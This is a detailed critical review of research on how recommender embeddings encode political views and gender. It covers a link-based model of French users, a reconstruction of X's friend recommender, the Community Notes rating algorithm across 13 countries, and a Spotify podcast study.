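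The margin is wide for L4 but narrow for L3, particularly because chance differences between small groups inflate global factors. The argument also does not rule out a combination of attributes. Young users who write in French and are interested in ecology may differ from the average by much more than any one of these groups does. The three factors add up to 1.15, which is more than either political factor, although the attributes would have to coincide almost perfectly to have that effect. A stricter test would compare left-wing and right-wing users who share the same language, age group, occupation and interests, or put all the attributes into one regression.

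Some attributes are also poorly measured. The five occupational classes cover only 20.5 per cent of users. Faverjon and colleagues argue that any occupation they missed must account for a very small fraction of users, smaller than the groups that L3 and L4 identify. But many biographies don't mention a job, so the unclassified users may have common occupations. If most schoolteachers in the panel leave out their job, for example, the analysis can't show whether L4 partly reflects being a schoolteacher.

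Interest in ecology raises a different problem, because in France it is partly a left-wing position. Adjusting for it would remove some of the politics that the researchers want to measure. The 0.4 might be better treated as a clue to what a political dimension contains. L4 has Reporterre and the left-wing site Basta among its top ten domains, so it may represent readers of the left-wing and environmental press more than the Left as a whole. Researchers could test this by checking whether users who mention ecology have higher values on L4 than other users with the same Left-Right position.

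The large gap between politics and gender also needs care, because Left-Right position varies continuously while gender has only two categories here. Suppose a dimension rises steadily with a normally distributed political scale, with a correlation of 0.5. The global factor is 0.63 if the scale extends 2.5 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the researchers knew only which half of the scale each user was in, it would be 0.40. This reduction would leave politics far ahead of gender. But the reduction is much greater if only a very small group at one end scores high. In the earlier example, the far-right 1 per cent of users averaged 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the other groups all averaged just below it. If users were split only into halves, each half would average about 0.02 standard deviations from the mean, so the factor would fall from 0.33 to about 0.02. L3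 and L4 therefore clearly follow politics more than gender at the extremes, but it is less clear by how much for typical users.

The evidence supports the conclusion that L3 and L4 follow politics more closely than they follow any other attribute the researchers measured. Faverjon concludes in the slides that socio-demographic factors affect the model but not its political dimensions, which is too strong given a factor of 0.45 for language. The slides also link L1 to users in business and IT, which shows that the method can detect other attributes when a dimension follows them.

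### Comparison with the shared links

*Relations between political preferences of users and recommendation algorithms on social medias* (2023), a conference abstract, compares a factor analysis of the input data with one of the embedding learned from it. Factor analysis looks for a few underlying patterns that account for much of the variation in a dataset. Profession and language were the main determinants of the input data, while political opinion became a significant determinant of the embedding. The abstract suggests that such comparisons could help assess how far algorithms are responsible for political polarization.

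Training on the links can change how prominent information about politics is compared with everything else, but it can't add political information that the links did not contain. The result therefore doesn't show that the recommender made users' behaviour more political.

Differences in language, for example, could cause this. Someone who shares mostly English-language sites differs from French-speaking users in thousands of columns of the table, so language can account for much of the variation in the raw data. The recommender has only 12 dimensions, and one of them may be enough to represent the English-language sites. That would leave 11 for differences among French speakers, including political ones. Politics would then be more prominent in the embedding than in the raw data, even though the model had not exaggerated anyone's views and its recommendations were no more partisan than what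 people already shared.

To show that the recommender emphasises politics, researchers would need to predict both politics and language for new users, first from the raw links and then from the embedding. If the embedding kept most of the political information but lost much of the language information, that would be evidence that training favours politics.

### Cause and effect

The abstract of the 2026 article says it gives a "step-by-step causal explanation" of how political representations form. The article later says it can't establish whether Left-Right opinions determine users' positions in the embedding. These statements are easier to reconcile if we separate two steps, from opinions to shared links and from shared links to the embedding.

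Because the researchers controlled the second step, they know that the model received only a table of links, so the political information in the embedding must have come from those links. The model learned it without political labels from engineers or the text and follow data that a platform holds. This is the experiment's clearest result, and a good reason to doubt that a platform can keep political opinions out of its recommender simply by not collecting them.

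The first step is observational. People's opinions probably influence what they share, but their education, where they live and who their friends are may influence it too. What they share also depends on which posts they see. Twitter's algorithms partly determined this for these users, so the model may have learned some of the algorithms' selection patterns along with the users' preferences.

Taking the labels from follows and the training data from shared links removes some shared errors, though not all. A journalist who covers the far right, for example, may both follow its MPs and link to its websites. But to produce factors as large as those for L3 and L4, such cases would have to be common, and the journalists would have to link mainly to the outlets they cover.

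### Politically engaged users and real platforms

Everyone in the panel had chosen to follow politicians. Faverjon and colleagues see this as an advantage, because ideological positions describe such people's behaviour well. They consider the panel representative of the politically engaged core of the platform's users. It is therefore well suited to finding political dimensions, but a poor basis for estimating how prominent politics would be in a recommender for the general public. A 12-dimension model trained on people who mostly share sport and music might not have two dimensions that correspond to the Left and the Right.

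The panel is also unusual in other ways. Of the accounts that M3 classified as individuals, 72.1 per cent appeared to belong to men. M3 classified 17 per cent of all the accounts as organisations, which may include newspapers and local party branches. An organisation that links to its own website hundreds of times could considerably influence a dimension, although it isn't a person with opinions. Retraining the model without the organisations would show whether L3 and L4 depend on them.

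Faverjon and colleagues argue that X's much larger system would probably learn politics as well. X has published a description of an embedding that, like theirs, ranks content by inner products, but is trained on follows and other engagement as well as shares. They argue that adding these signals should preserve the Left-Right structure, because political opinions also influence the other kinds of behaviour and spatial models are designed to disentangle several influences at once.

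The first reason is a convincing argument that a platform's embedding would encode users' politics. If links alone reveal people's politics, links combined with follows and likes should reveal at least as much, as long as the embedding has room for the information. The second reason is weaker, because an embedding that allows negative coordinates could spread the same information over hundreds of dimensions, none of which correlates closely with politics.

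## X's friend recommender, reconstructed from donated data

Faverjon and colleagues had to argue by analogy from their own model to X's. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied X's recommender more directly. X doesn't release the embedding behind its friend recommendations, so they collected the recommendations and inferred the positions most likely to have produced them.

### Collecting the recommendations

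X suggests accounts to its users under the heading "Who to follow". In autumn 2022 the researchers appealed for volunteers in newspapers, on the radio and through advertisements on Twitter. Instead of payment, they offered each volunteer an analysis of how politically diverse their feed was. The volunteers installed a browser plug-in that recorded 2,549,008 suggestions shown to 682 people between 1 January 2023 and 1 May 2024.

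The recommendations included more than 105,000 different accounts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti kept those that X had recommended to at least two volunteers, which together with the volunteers' own accounts made 26,509. They also collected each account's profile and latest 200 posts, and the follow links among the accounts.

Many of the accounts don't belong to typical users. They have a median of 7,987 followers, and up to 30.1 per cent had the check mark that Twitter used to give mainly to public figures, journalists and influential organisations. The paper says the results cover "large numbers of regular individuals", which fits the volunteers better than the accounts X recommended to them. A campaigner's politics is probably easier to infer from follow links than a casual user's, so the correlations may be lower among ordinary users.

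### X's scoring function

The reconstruction relies on a description by the company's own engineers. El-Kishky, Markovich and colleagues (2022), in *TwHIN*, explain how Twitter embedded a network of more than a billion users, posts, advertisers and other entities, joined by more than 100 billion links. The links are of several types, such as "follows" and "favourites". Every entity has a position φ, and every type of link has a list of numbers of the same length. The score for a link of type r from source s to target t is

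f(s, r, t) = (φₛ + φᵣ)ᵀφₜ = φₛ · φₜ + φᵣ · φₜ

The first term measures how well the two accounts match and is the same in both directions. The second depends only on the target, so it raises or lowers that account's score for everybody. Suppose a reader is at (1, 0), a newspaper at (2, 1) and the "follows" list is (0, 3). The match between reader and newspaper is 2. The score for the reader following the newspaper is 2 + 3 = 5, and the score for the newspaper following the reader is 2 + 0 = 2.

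To fit the observed links, the model must give accounts with many followers high values along the "follows" list, so some direction in the embedding will almost certainly be related to popularity.

Training raises the scores of real links and lowers those of fake ones. The software makes a fake link by replacing the account at one end of a real link with a randomly chosen account. It uses the logistic function to convert each score into a probability that the link is real, and adjusts the positions to distinguish real links from fake ones as well as possible.

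### Fitting the positions

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same scoring function and, following X's implementation, 256 dimensions. Their two types of link were "follow", which is part of X's own network, and "who to follow", which means that X recommended account t to user s. El-Kishky and colleagues do not describe the second type. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti added it so that the positions would have to account for X's recommendations as well as the follow network.

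The data held 4,441,670 follow links and 110,164 recommendation links, and the researchers generated three fake links for each real one. They then looked for the positions that maximise

L = α · L_recommendations + (1 − α) · L_follows

Each L on the right sums, over all links of that type, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, "real" or "fake". The best value of α was 0.626, which gave an AUC of 0.756 on links set aside for tuning. Training on either type of link alone gave an AUC below 0.65. Values of 0.426 and 0.876 for α both gave about 0.75, so its exact value hardly matters.

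An α of 0.626 sounds as if the recommendations dominate the fit, but it is a weight per link. Each recommendation counts 1.67 times as much as each follow, and there are 40 times as many follows. The recommendations' share of the total weight is

(0.626 × 110,164) / (0.626 × 110,164 + 0.374 × 4,441,670) ≈ 4%

The result is mainly an embedding of the follow network, made with X's published method and adjusted to fit X's recommendations. The recommendations alone could not have determined the positions, because there are only about four for each recommended account, and each account has 256 coordinates.

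### How well the copy predicts X's recommendations

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti held back a tenth of the recommendations and tested whether the embedding could tell them from friends of friends that X had not recommended ("friends" here are the accounts a user follows). Accounts chosen at random would be easy to reject, because X draws heavily on friends of friends. In the data, 62.4 per cent of recommendations were for accounts that at least one of the volunteer's friends already followed, and half of these were for accounts followed by at least eight of them.

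The AUC was 0.700, so the embedding ranked a recommended account above an unrecommended one in 70 per cent of pairs. A second test mixed each volunteer's held-back recommendations with 100 randomly sampled friends of friends that X had not recommended. The embedding's top-ranked account was a real recommendation in 72.5 per cent of cases. Of the top three, the number X usually displays, 69.1 per cent were real, and of the top ten, 64.3 per cent were. Volunteers had about 16 held-back recommendations each on average, so guessing would be right roughly 14 per cent of the time.

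Both results need to be compared with simple rules, but the choice of negative examples can make such rules look worse than they are. One such rule ranks accounts by how many of the user's friends follow them. Every negative example has at least one friend following it, while 37.6 per cent of the real recommendations have none, so the rule ranks those recommendations below every negative. Even if it ordered three-quarters of the remaining pairs correctly, its AUC would be 0.624 × 0.75 = 0.47, below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The choice of negatives would explain such a low score, which would not mean that X avoids accounts popular with a user's friends.

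The same rule of counting shared friends might do well in the second test, where only the top of the ranking counts. It would rank first an account that many of the volunteer's friends follow, and the friends of friends that X recommends have substantially more of these connections than those it doesn't. The 72.5 per cent is impressive compared with guessing, but measuring how much the embedding adds would require comparing that result with the rule's.

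### How stable the positions are

The embedding has 6.8 million coordinates (26,509 × 256) fitted to 4.6 million real links and the fake ones, so another run could produce quite different positions. To measure the difference, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti retrained the model under various conditions and found the affine transformation (any combination of rotating, stretching, skewing and shifting) that best matched one version to another. R² is the share of the variation in positions that agrees after this matching.

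| Change to the training | R² |
|---|---|
| None, 3 passes through the data | 0.848 |
| None, 10 passes | 0.775 |
| Fake recommendations added (19.6%) | 0.842 |
| Fake recommendations added (39.2%) | 0.818 |
| Friends removed at random (36.9%) | 0.802 |
| Recommendations before May 2023 only | 0.784 |
| Recommendations after May 2023 only | 0.773 |
| Recommendations to 284 men only | 0.654 |
| Recommendations to 218 left-leaning volunteers only | 0.611 |
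| Recommendations to 186 volunteers over 35 only | 0.552 |

The first row is the benchmark for the others. Even with identical data, about 15 per cent of the variation differs between runs, because training starts from random values and involves random choices.

The fake recommendations stand in for suggestions that volunteers saw on their phones, where the plug-in couldn't record them. The researchers estimate that the plug-in would have missed up to 19.6 per cent of the accounts X recommended if volunteers did half their browsing on other devices. Adding that many fake recommendations lowered R² by less than 0.01. This suggests that random gaps in the data have little effect, but the test doesn't cover the possibility that X recommended systematically different accounts on phones.

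The make-up of the volunteers seems to matter more. Restricting the recommendations to one group of volunteers lowered R² to between 0.55 and 0.65, but it also left far fewer recommendations to learn from. Training on 186 volunteers chosen at random would separate the effect of having fewer volunteers from the effect of having older ones. The drops also suggest that the recommendations influence the positions more than their 4 per cent share of the weight implies, unless the smaller datasets also left out follow links.

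Longer training makes the versions agree less. The paper gives the main embedding's training length as eight passes in one place and three in another.

For labelling, the stability of the Left-Right direction matters more than the average over 256 dimensions. This direction may be much more stable than the rest of the space, or less stable. Correlating accounts' Left-Right positions between two versions would measure its stability directly.

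### What the embedding encodes

For each attribute, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used CCA to find the direction along which accounts' positions correlate with it most strongly.

| Attribute | Source of the labels | Correlation | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-Right | politicians followed | 0.887 | 79% |
| Anti-elite attitudes | politicians followed | 0.863 | 74% |
| Interest in news | text of posts | 0.848 | 72% |
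| Popularity | number of followers | 0.730 | 53% |
| Age | profile (M3) | 0.562 | 32% |
| Gender | profile (M3) | 0.384 | 15% |

None of these is a product of chance, and with this many accounts the search over 256 dimensions inflates the figures only slightly.

The result for news is the most surprising in the table. Software assigned the label by classifying what people post, while the embedding comes from who follows whom and whom X recommends. The correlation of 0.848 shows that positions in the embedding can carry a lot of information about an attribute that was labelled without using follow links. The result for popularity is less informative because the scoring function itself makes the model likely to represent how many followers an account has.

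### Follow links on both sides

The labels for Left-Right and anti-elite attitudes come from follow links, because ideology scaling places people by the politicians they follow. If a politician is among the 26,509 accounts, the same link can help determine both a user's label and their position in the embedding, so some correlation between the two would be automatic.

This direct overlap is probably small. Each account has an average of 168 follow links within the set. In Vendeville and colleagues' larger French dataset, users follow about ten members of parliament. If that holds for the labelled accounts here, politicians make up at most about 6 per cent of their links. However, people whom X recommends to politically interested volunteers may well follow more politicians.

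Indirect overlap is harder to limit. The left-wing journalist who follows right-wing politicians for work probably follows right-wing commentators and activists as well, so the embedding would misplace her even if the politicians were excluded. Putting more weight on the recommendations wouldn't remove the problem, even with α set to 1, because X bases its recommendations partly on follow links.

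Two sources of evidence don't depend on follow links, and one is the text of posts. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti listed the words and hashtags typical of the 10% of accounts at each end of the Left-Right direction. These lists can show that the ends of the direction are political, but not whether the direction orders the accounts in between correctly, or whether the correlation should be 0.887 or 0.7. They also listed the accounts that each group follows unusually often, but this evidence isn't independent, because the embedding was fitted partly to those follow links.

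The other source is the volunteers' ratings of themselves on an 11-point political scale. Errors in ideology scaling wouldn't affect a correlation between these ratings and the volunteers' positions along the Left-Right direction. But the correlation would include at most 682 people, most of them on the left, so it couldn't be very precise about the rest of the scale.

The authors accept that their reconstruction depends largely on the follower network. They argue that if a recommender can learn ideology from only some of X's input signals, the full system must be able to learn it too, "at least locally". This fairly answers the objection that they lacked X's data on likes and shares, but it doesn't address shared errors, which could inflate the correlation however many signals X uses.

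The researchers could easily test the direct overlap by refitting the embedding without any links to politicians, keeping the labels as they are, and computing the correlation again. They already refitted it without the links between several groups of users when checking its stability. If the correlation stayed near 0.887, the politicians' links would not be responsible for it. A large fall would mean that the correlation partly measures the same links twice. The journalist's other follows would still be in the data, and only labels from outside X can address those.

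Circularity casts doubt on the size of the correlation more than on its existence. Shared error would have to be very large to explain the difference between 0.887 and the 0.194 that chance could produce, and the result for news shows that this embedding can reflect an attribute very closely without help from the labels.

### Whether Left-Right is separate from the other attributes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that the embedding stores the attributes in "largely orthogonal" (perpendicular) directions. If so, the Left-Right direction does not simply track age or popularity. The largest cosine between any two directions is 0.304, for age and interest in news, followed by −0.229 for age and gender and −0.168 for popularity and gender. Only the first is statistically significant.

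But accounts' positions along these directions are much less independent. The Spearman correlation is 0.620 between age and news, −0.524 between age and anti-elite attitudes, and 0.404 between popularity and Left-Right.

The two measures can disagree because accounts vary more along some dimensions than others. Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated dimensions, x and y, with standard deviations of 3 and 1. The directions x + y and x − y are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. The correlation between positions along them is

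(3² − 1²) / (3² + 1²) = 0.8

because both sums consist mostly of x.

Correlation is the right measure for judging whether a label really reflects another attribute, because it compares how the embedding orders people. Positions along the Left-Right direction correlate at 0.172 with positions along the age direction and −0.275 with those along the gender direction. Age therefore accounts for 3 per cent of the variation in Left-Right rank, gender for 8 per cent, and popularity for 16 per cent, so none of these attributes alone could produce the Left-Right ordering. A stricter test would predict Left-Right positions from all the other directions at once.

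Accounts that the embedding places further right also tend to be ones it places among the popular. Perhaps the right-wing accounts in this sample have more followers. The correlation could also come from the 69 per cent of accounts without a political label, which probably include foreign celebrities and companies. CCA still assigns these accounts a Left-Right position, and the Left-Right and popularity directions would correlate if the popular ones landed on the right for reasons unrelated to politics. Computing the correlation among the labelled accounts alone would distinguish these explanations.

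Correlations can also be low when a relationship is curved, as it is between Left-Right position and hostility to elites in France. The paper limits its claim of separateness to linear encoding.

The lack of statistical significance means only that the test found no clear evidence of alignment, so it doesn't support the claim that the directions are perpendicular either. The cosine of −0.229 looks large, since two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±0.06. It probably fell short of significance because regression on shuffled labels puts its biggest weights on dimensions along which accounts hardly differ. The resulting meaningless directions are concentrated in a small part of the space, where large cosines arise more often by chance.

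It is also unclear how stable the cosines are. The researchers compared versions of the embedding after applying the best-fitting affine transformation. Such transformations can change cosines, but not the best achievable correlation with an attribute. In the example, multiplying everyone's y by 3 gives both dimensions a standard deviation of 3. The weights that recover the old positions become (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8, while the correlation stays at 0.8.

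X's scoring function restricts such changes. Unlike in an ordinary matrix factorization, each account has a single position, used both when it follows and when others follow it, so stretching a dimension changes the scores. Among linear changes, only rotations and reflections preserve all the scores, and these also preserve cosines. In principle, the cosines are therefore more meaningful here than in most recommenders. But separate training runs differ by more than a rotation in practice. Recomputing the cosines in each retrained version would show how much this matters.

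### From the copy to the real system

Even if the reconstruction has a real Left-Right direction that is separate from the others, X's own recommender may not have one, because a copy can reproduce a system's output without resembling its internal values. People on X tend to follow others who share their views, so a recommender that only suggested friends of friends, without using an embedding, would still produce politically patterned recommendations. An embedding fitted to those recommendations would probably contain a Left-Right direction.

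A simulation could measure this risk. The researchers would build a recommender whose embedding contains no political information, use it to generate recommendations for the volunteers, and run the whole reconstruction on those recommendations. If a strong Left-Right direction still appeared, it would have come from the follow links or the fitting.

We have good reason to think X used an embedding, because its engineers published the design and tested it on "Who to follow". X's embedding had to represent users, posts and advertisers worldwide, whereas the copy's 256 dimensions represent 26,509 accounts connected to 682 volunteers, so French politics could easily take up a much larger part of the copy than of the original. But X also has to make good suggestions to French users, and for many of them that requires some representation of whom people with similar politics follow. This is presumably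 what "at least locally" means in the paper.

A single position per user may also poorly describe how X finds candidates. In tests by El-Kishky and colleagues, searching near a user's position recovered 0.58 per cent of the relevant accounts in the first ten results. They then sorted tweets and other non-user items into clusters, represented each user by the centres of the clusters that the user engages with most, and searched near each centre. This raised the figure to 3.70 per cent. Someone who engages with posts about both left-wing politics and football would have two centres, each with its own Left-Right position, so the user's overall position would misrepresent where the system searches. Politics could still affect the results, because the clusters lie in the same space.

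Twitter also trained one embedding around follows and another around engagement with posts, to keep the two from interfering with each other. After ranking, the platform applies further rules for diversity, moderation and balance, which the reconstruction doesn't model. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti answer that traces of politics remain visible in the recommendations despite these rules. This is a reasonable argument if those traces don't come from the follow links used in the fit.

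The engineers' own experiments provide some evidence about what the original embedding learned. They added the embedding position of a tweet's author to a language model that detects offensive tweets. Accuracy, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.469 to 0.516 on one collection of tweets and fell slightly on another, from 0.727 to 0.717. In the first collection, the real system's embedding evidently contained information about who posts offensive content, although it had never received labels for such content. This result does not concern Left-Right position, but it shows that the embedding captured something about users that it was not trained to capture.

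Twitter also used the embedding to rank advertisements, where it helped to reduce the cost of each conversion, such as a purchase or an app installation, by 10.3 per cent. The engineers found that it improved search results too. Political information in the embedding would therefore have been available to these systems as well as to the friend recommender. Because the other systems depended on the coordinates staying much the same, the engineers started each new version from the values of the previous one instead of retraining from random values, which would have changed all the coordinates. A Left-Right direction found in one version would probably have worked in the next.

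It is uncertain whether X still recommends friends this way. xAI has published code for X's "For You" feed of posts. ByteByteGo's *The Algorithm That Powers Your X (Twitter) Post* explains that one network turns a user's features and past engagement into an embedding, a second network produces an embedding for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose embeddings have the highest inner products with the user's. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models, then ranks these posts. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* quotes the developers' claim to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

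A Left-Right direction could still affect which posts this system retrieves, because retrieval uses inner products. The transformer that runs after retrieval can combine information in more complicated ways, which a search for straight directions might miss. But the code concerns posts, and the update notes in xAI's *x algorithm* list "who to follow" as a new source of candidates for the feed without explaining how X chooses the accounts. The study is therefore best read as evidence about X between January 2023 and May 2024.

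### Unlabelled politics and data protection

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveals political opinions, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti argue that X's recommender does this inadvertently, and that regulators face a dilemma. If the rule covers political information that a model has learned by itself, regulators must define how much of it counts, and many ordinary AI systems may be illegal. If it doesn't, a platform could use the same labelling methods to find a political direction and target people along it while claiming to comply. Judgments of the EU's Court of Justice favour the broad reading. In *OT* (2022), the court held that Article 9 extends to data that reveals sensitive facts only through inference. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held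 that the prohibition applies regardless of whether the sensitive information is correct or the company intended to obtain it. X therefore could not defend itself just by saying that the processing was inadvertent. But neither case was about unlabelled coordinates, and X could argue that these reveal nothing until someone compares them with political labels from elsewhere, as the researchers did. A regulator would also want to examine X's own embedding, because a correlation in a reconstruction is a good reason to investigate but weak evidence of what X processed.

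## Deployed systems whose internal values can be read

Outsiders can recompute the internal values of another X system, Community Notes, because its code and ratings are public. Volunteers write short corrections to other people's posts and rate each other's notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes to display. The algorithm is a matrix factorization with a single latent factor. Companies can also examine their own embeddings, as researchers at Spotify did with a podcast recommender.

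### How Community Notes chooses notes

Twitter's researchers described the model in *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name. The predicted rating of note n by contributor u is

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generously the contributor rates, and i_n is how helpful the note seems after accounting for the other terms. f_u and f_n are single numbers for the contributor and the note. Their product raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs.

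An ordinary recommender would use that product to show people the notes they are likely to agree with. Community Notes instead selects notes mainly by the note's intercept, i_n, which is the same for every user. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the core model rates a note as helpful, and so eligible for display, if i_n is at least 0.40. It rejects the note if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Between those values, the note needs more ratings.

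Training penalises squared intercepts five times as heavily as squared factors. If a factor and an intercept could explain the same ratings, most of the credit therefore goes to the factor. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, all contributors are equally generous, left-wing contributors have a factor of −1 and right-wing ones a factor of 1. Three made-up notes have 20 ratings each:

| | Left-wing raters | Right-wing raters | Note factor | Note intercept |
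|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 10, all "Helpful" | 10, all "Helpful" | 0 | 0.50 |
| Note B | 10, all "Not Helpful" | 10, all "Helpful" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note C | none | 20, all "Helpful" | 0.42 | 0.08 |

Only Note A's intercept reaches 0.40. Nobody rated Note C unhelpful, but its ratings all come from one side, so the model attributes most of its helpful ratings to shared politics. If we swapped the two penalties, Note C's intercept would be 0.42 and it would pass.

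### What is easier about a single factor

This model has only one factor, so a researcher labelling it cannot rotate the factor into other dimensions or search for the direction that best matches a user attribute. This makes chance matches much less of a concern. The factor's sign and scale are still arbitrary, but neither affects the size of its correlation with an attribute.

Because the model has intercepts, the predicted ratings also don't determine the factor's zero point. If we subtract 1 from every contributor's factor, left-wing contributors move to −2 and right-wing ones to 0. Raising Note B's intercept from 0 to 0.5 then keeps its predicted ratings the same, but the note would now qualify for display. Only the penalties rule this version out. Moving the zero point changes who counts as neutral and which notes appear to have support from both sides, but not which end of the factor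 is left-wing.

A single factor may be hard to name even if it is easy to find. If contributors disagree about several things, the model has to fit all those disagreements with one number, which may end up as a blend of them.

### What the factor follows in 13 countries

To find out what the factor represents, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti recomputed it from all the ratings X had released by March 2025 (*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, 2025). The release covered 1.88 million notes and 135 million ratings by 1.15 million contributors. They fitted only the core model, without X's additional rules. Their note intercepts still separated the notes X had labelled helpful from all others with an AUC of 0.92, so the recomputed values come close to those X acted on.

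X doesn't reveal which accounts the contributors own, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti couldn't compare a contributor's factor with that contributor's politics. They instead used the users whose posts the notes criticise, and estimated those users' politics from the politicians they follow.

In the US Congress, 95.0 per cent of notes on Republican members' posts have a negative factor, and 94.6 per cent of notes on Democratic members' posts have a positive one. Contributors with negative factors tend to approve of notes with negative factors, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. These contributors are presumably left-wing and welcome corrections to Republicans. One passage in the article describes their ratings the other way round, but that would contradict the formula.

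The news outlets that contributors cite in their notes support this reading. Ratings of the outlets' political slant by the organisation Ad Fontes have a correlation of 0.744 with the factors of the contributors who cite them. This evidence concerns the contributors themselves and doesn't depend on follow links.

The study compares countries by AUC instead of correlation. For each country, the researchers took the axis of the follower network that best explains which politicians people follow, and tested how well an author's position on it predicts the sign of the factor for notes on that author's posts. The AUC averaged 0.808 and ranged from 0.729 in Israel to 0.850 in Poland. An author's politics could not predict every sign, because notes on the same author's posts can differ in sign. Among accounts with at least ten notes, 83.6 per cent of an account's notes had the same sign.

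The main axis of a country's politics is not always Left-Right. In Japan and Brazil, the factor also follows attitudes to elites and institutions. In Poland, users who describe themselves as left-wing tend to come out to the right of those who call themselves right-wing. This happens because the scale comes from an expert survey whose Left-Right questions are mostly about economics, and the conservative Law and Justice party has some left-leaning economic policies. The factor clearly follows Polish politics, but whether to call it "Left-Right" depends on whether we mean economics or culture.

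The factor has the same orientation in all 13 countries, with negative values for notes on right-wing posts. The model would fit equally well with every sign reversed, so fitting each country separately could have produced different orientations in different countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute the agreement to X fitting all countries together and to most contributors outside the US also rating American notes, which puts the countries on a common scale.

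### What this means for polarizing posts

A note that the two sides rate in opposite ways gets a large factor and a low intercept, even if it is accurate. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that Community Notes under-moderates polarizing content by design, and compared the share of notes labelled helpful around four elections:

| Election | Election notes | All notes in the same period |
|---|---|---|
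| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39 per cent of notes about scams and impersonation succeeded. The formula would produce this pattern, but these figures don't show how many of the rejected notes were accurate. Election notes may more often be one-sided or deal with claims that are hard to check.

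Agents of Influence's *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* describes an easily checked rumour from June 2026 that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. He had received 21,870, but a news agency's feed had updated some candidates' totals a minute before his. People and AI systems submitted more than 50 notes pointing out the mistake. X displayed none of them, though they did not lack ratings.

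### Changes since the study, and a possible second factor

Community Notes now combines several models, including separate ones for particular topics and groups of contributors. But each still represents viewpoints with a single factor, according to *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026). X says it uses one factor to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as the data grows. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, X has let AI accounts write notes since late 2025, but humans still rate them. The ideological reading of the factor therefore probably still applies.

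Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the core model with up to three factors and measured its error on ratings held out from training:

| Number of factors | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.377 |
| 1 | 0.309 |
| 2 | 0.290 |
| 3 | 0.289 |

The second factor adds about a quarter as much accuracy as the first, and the third adds hardly any. Held-out error is the right test here because, with shuffled ratings, a second factor still accounted for half of the variation in the notes' positions but didn't improve predictions.

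They named the factors from the topics of the notes. Notes on immigration and elections are far from zero on the first factor, which they call left/right. On average, notes on COVID and Ukraine are furthest from zero on the second, which they call trust in institutions, although they had no measurements of anybody's trust.

Using two factors also brings back the rotation problem. Andreou and Sirivianos chose the rotation in which the first factor accounts for as much variation among notes as possible. Resampling the notes moved that axis by only 0.14 degrees. But when they refitted the model without the COVID and Ukraine notes, the contributors' new second factor correlated only weakly (0.26 in absolute value) with each of the two original factors. This new factor still helped predict how the same contributors rated the COVID and Ukraine notes. These results are good evidence that contributors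 differ in at least two ways, but weak evidence that trust in institutions is one of them.

The second divide may affect which notes X publishes, even though X's model has no factor for it. Among notes that hardly split contributors on the first factor and have at least 100 ratings, X published 71.5 per cent of those closest to zero on the second factor and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from it. Some of the unpublished notes may be worse than the published ones. X still wouldn't publish them under its current rule if it added the second factor to its model, because their intercepts are low with or without it.

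Such results are becoming harder to check. X keeps only its latest data release online, and the number of usable ratings fell from 212.9 million in the June 2026 release to 55.7 million in July's.

### Gender in a podcast recommender

Spotify's researchers had the opposite combination, a private model and labelled users. In *Evaluation Framework for Understanding Sensitive Attribute Association Bias*, Beattie, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a production-level neural network that selects podcasts for a later system to rank. They use "attribute association bias" to mean that positions in the embedding are associated with a sensitive attribute, whether or not the model received that attribute as an input. For example, a podcast has no gender, but its position may be closer to women's positions than to men's.

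Their basic measure, entity attribute association, compares a podcast p with a group of women F and a group of men M:

EAA(p) = average cosine(p, women in F) − average cosine(p, men in M)

A podcast whose average cosine similarity is 0.3 with women and 0.1 with men scores 0.2. To compare two genres, the researchers add up the scores in each and subtract one total from the other. They also compute an effect size, which is the difference between the genres' average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

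A separate measure, R-RIPA, is the average cosine between a genre's podcasts and a "gender direction". The researchers found this direction in several ways. The simplest was to subtract the average position of one gender from that of the other. They also trained a linear classifier to tell men from women and used its weights. In a third method, they paired men and women at random and found the main pattern in their differences. Unsurprisingly, this method failed one of the significance tests, because two random people differ in many tastes unrelated to gender.

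The test used 9,500 women and 9,500 men in the United States and 31,181 English-language podcasts. It focused on true crime, which has a mostly female audience, and sport, which has a mostly male one. The researchers trained the model once with the user's gender as an input and once without it.

| | With gender | Without gender |
|---|---|---|
| Gender predicted from user's position | 99.3% correct | 82.9% correct |
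| Gender predicted from three podcasts in the user's history | 83.2% correct | 82.9% correct |
| Difference between genre totals | 612 | 481 |
| Effect size | 1.81 | 1.78 |

The 99.3 per cent is unremarkable because the model received gender as an input. Without that input, a user's embedding predicts gender about as well as three podcasts from their history do. The remaining information therefore probably comes from what people listen to, and deleting the gender column can't remove it.

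Beattie and colleagues report that removing gender reduced the bias significantly but left a significant amount. The finding that bias remained is more convincing, because the difference between the totals fell by 22 per cent but the effect size hardly changed. The scores as a whole moved closer together, and the genres remained about as distinct as before.

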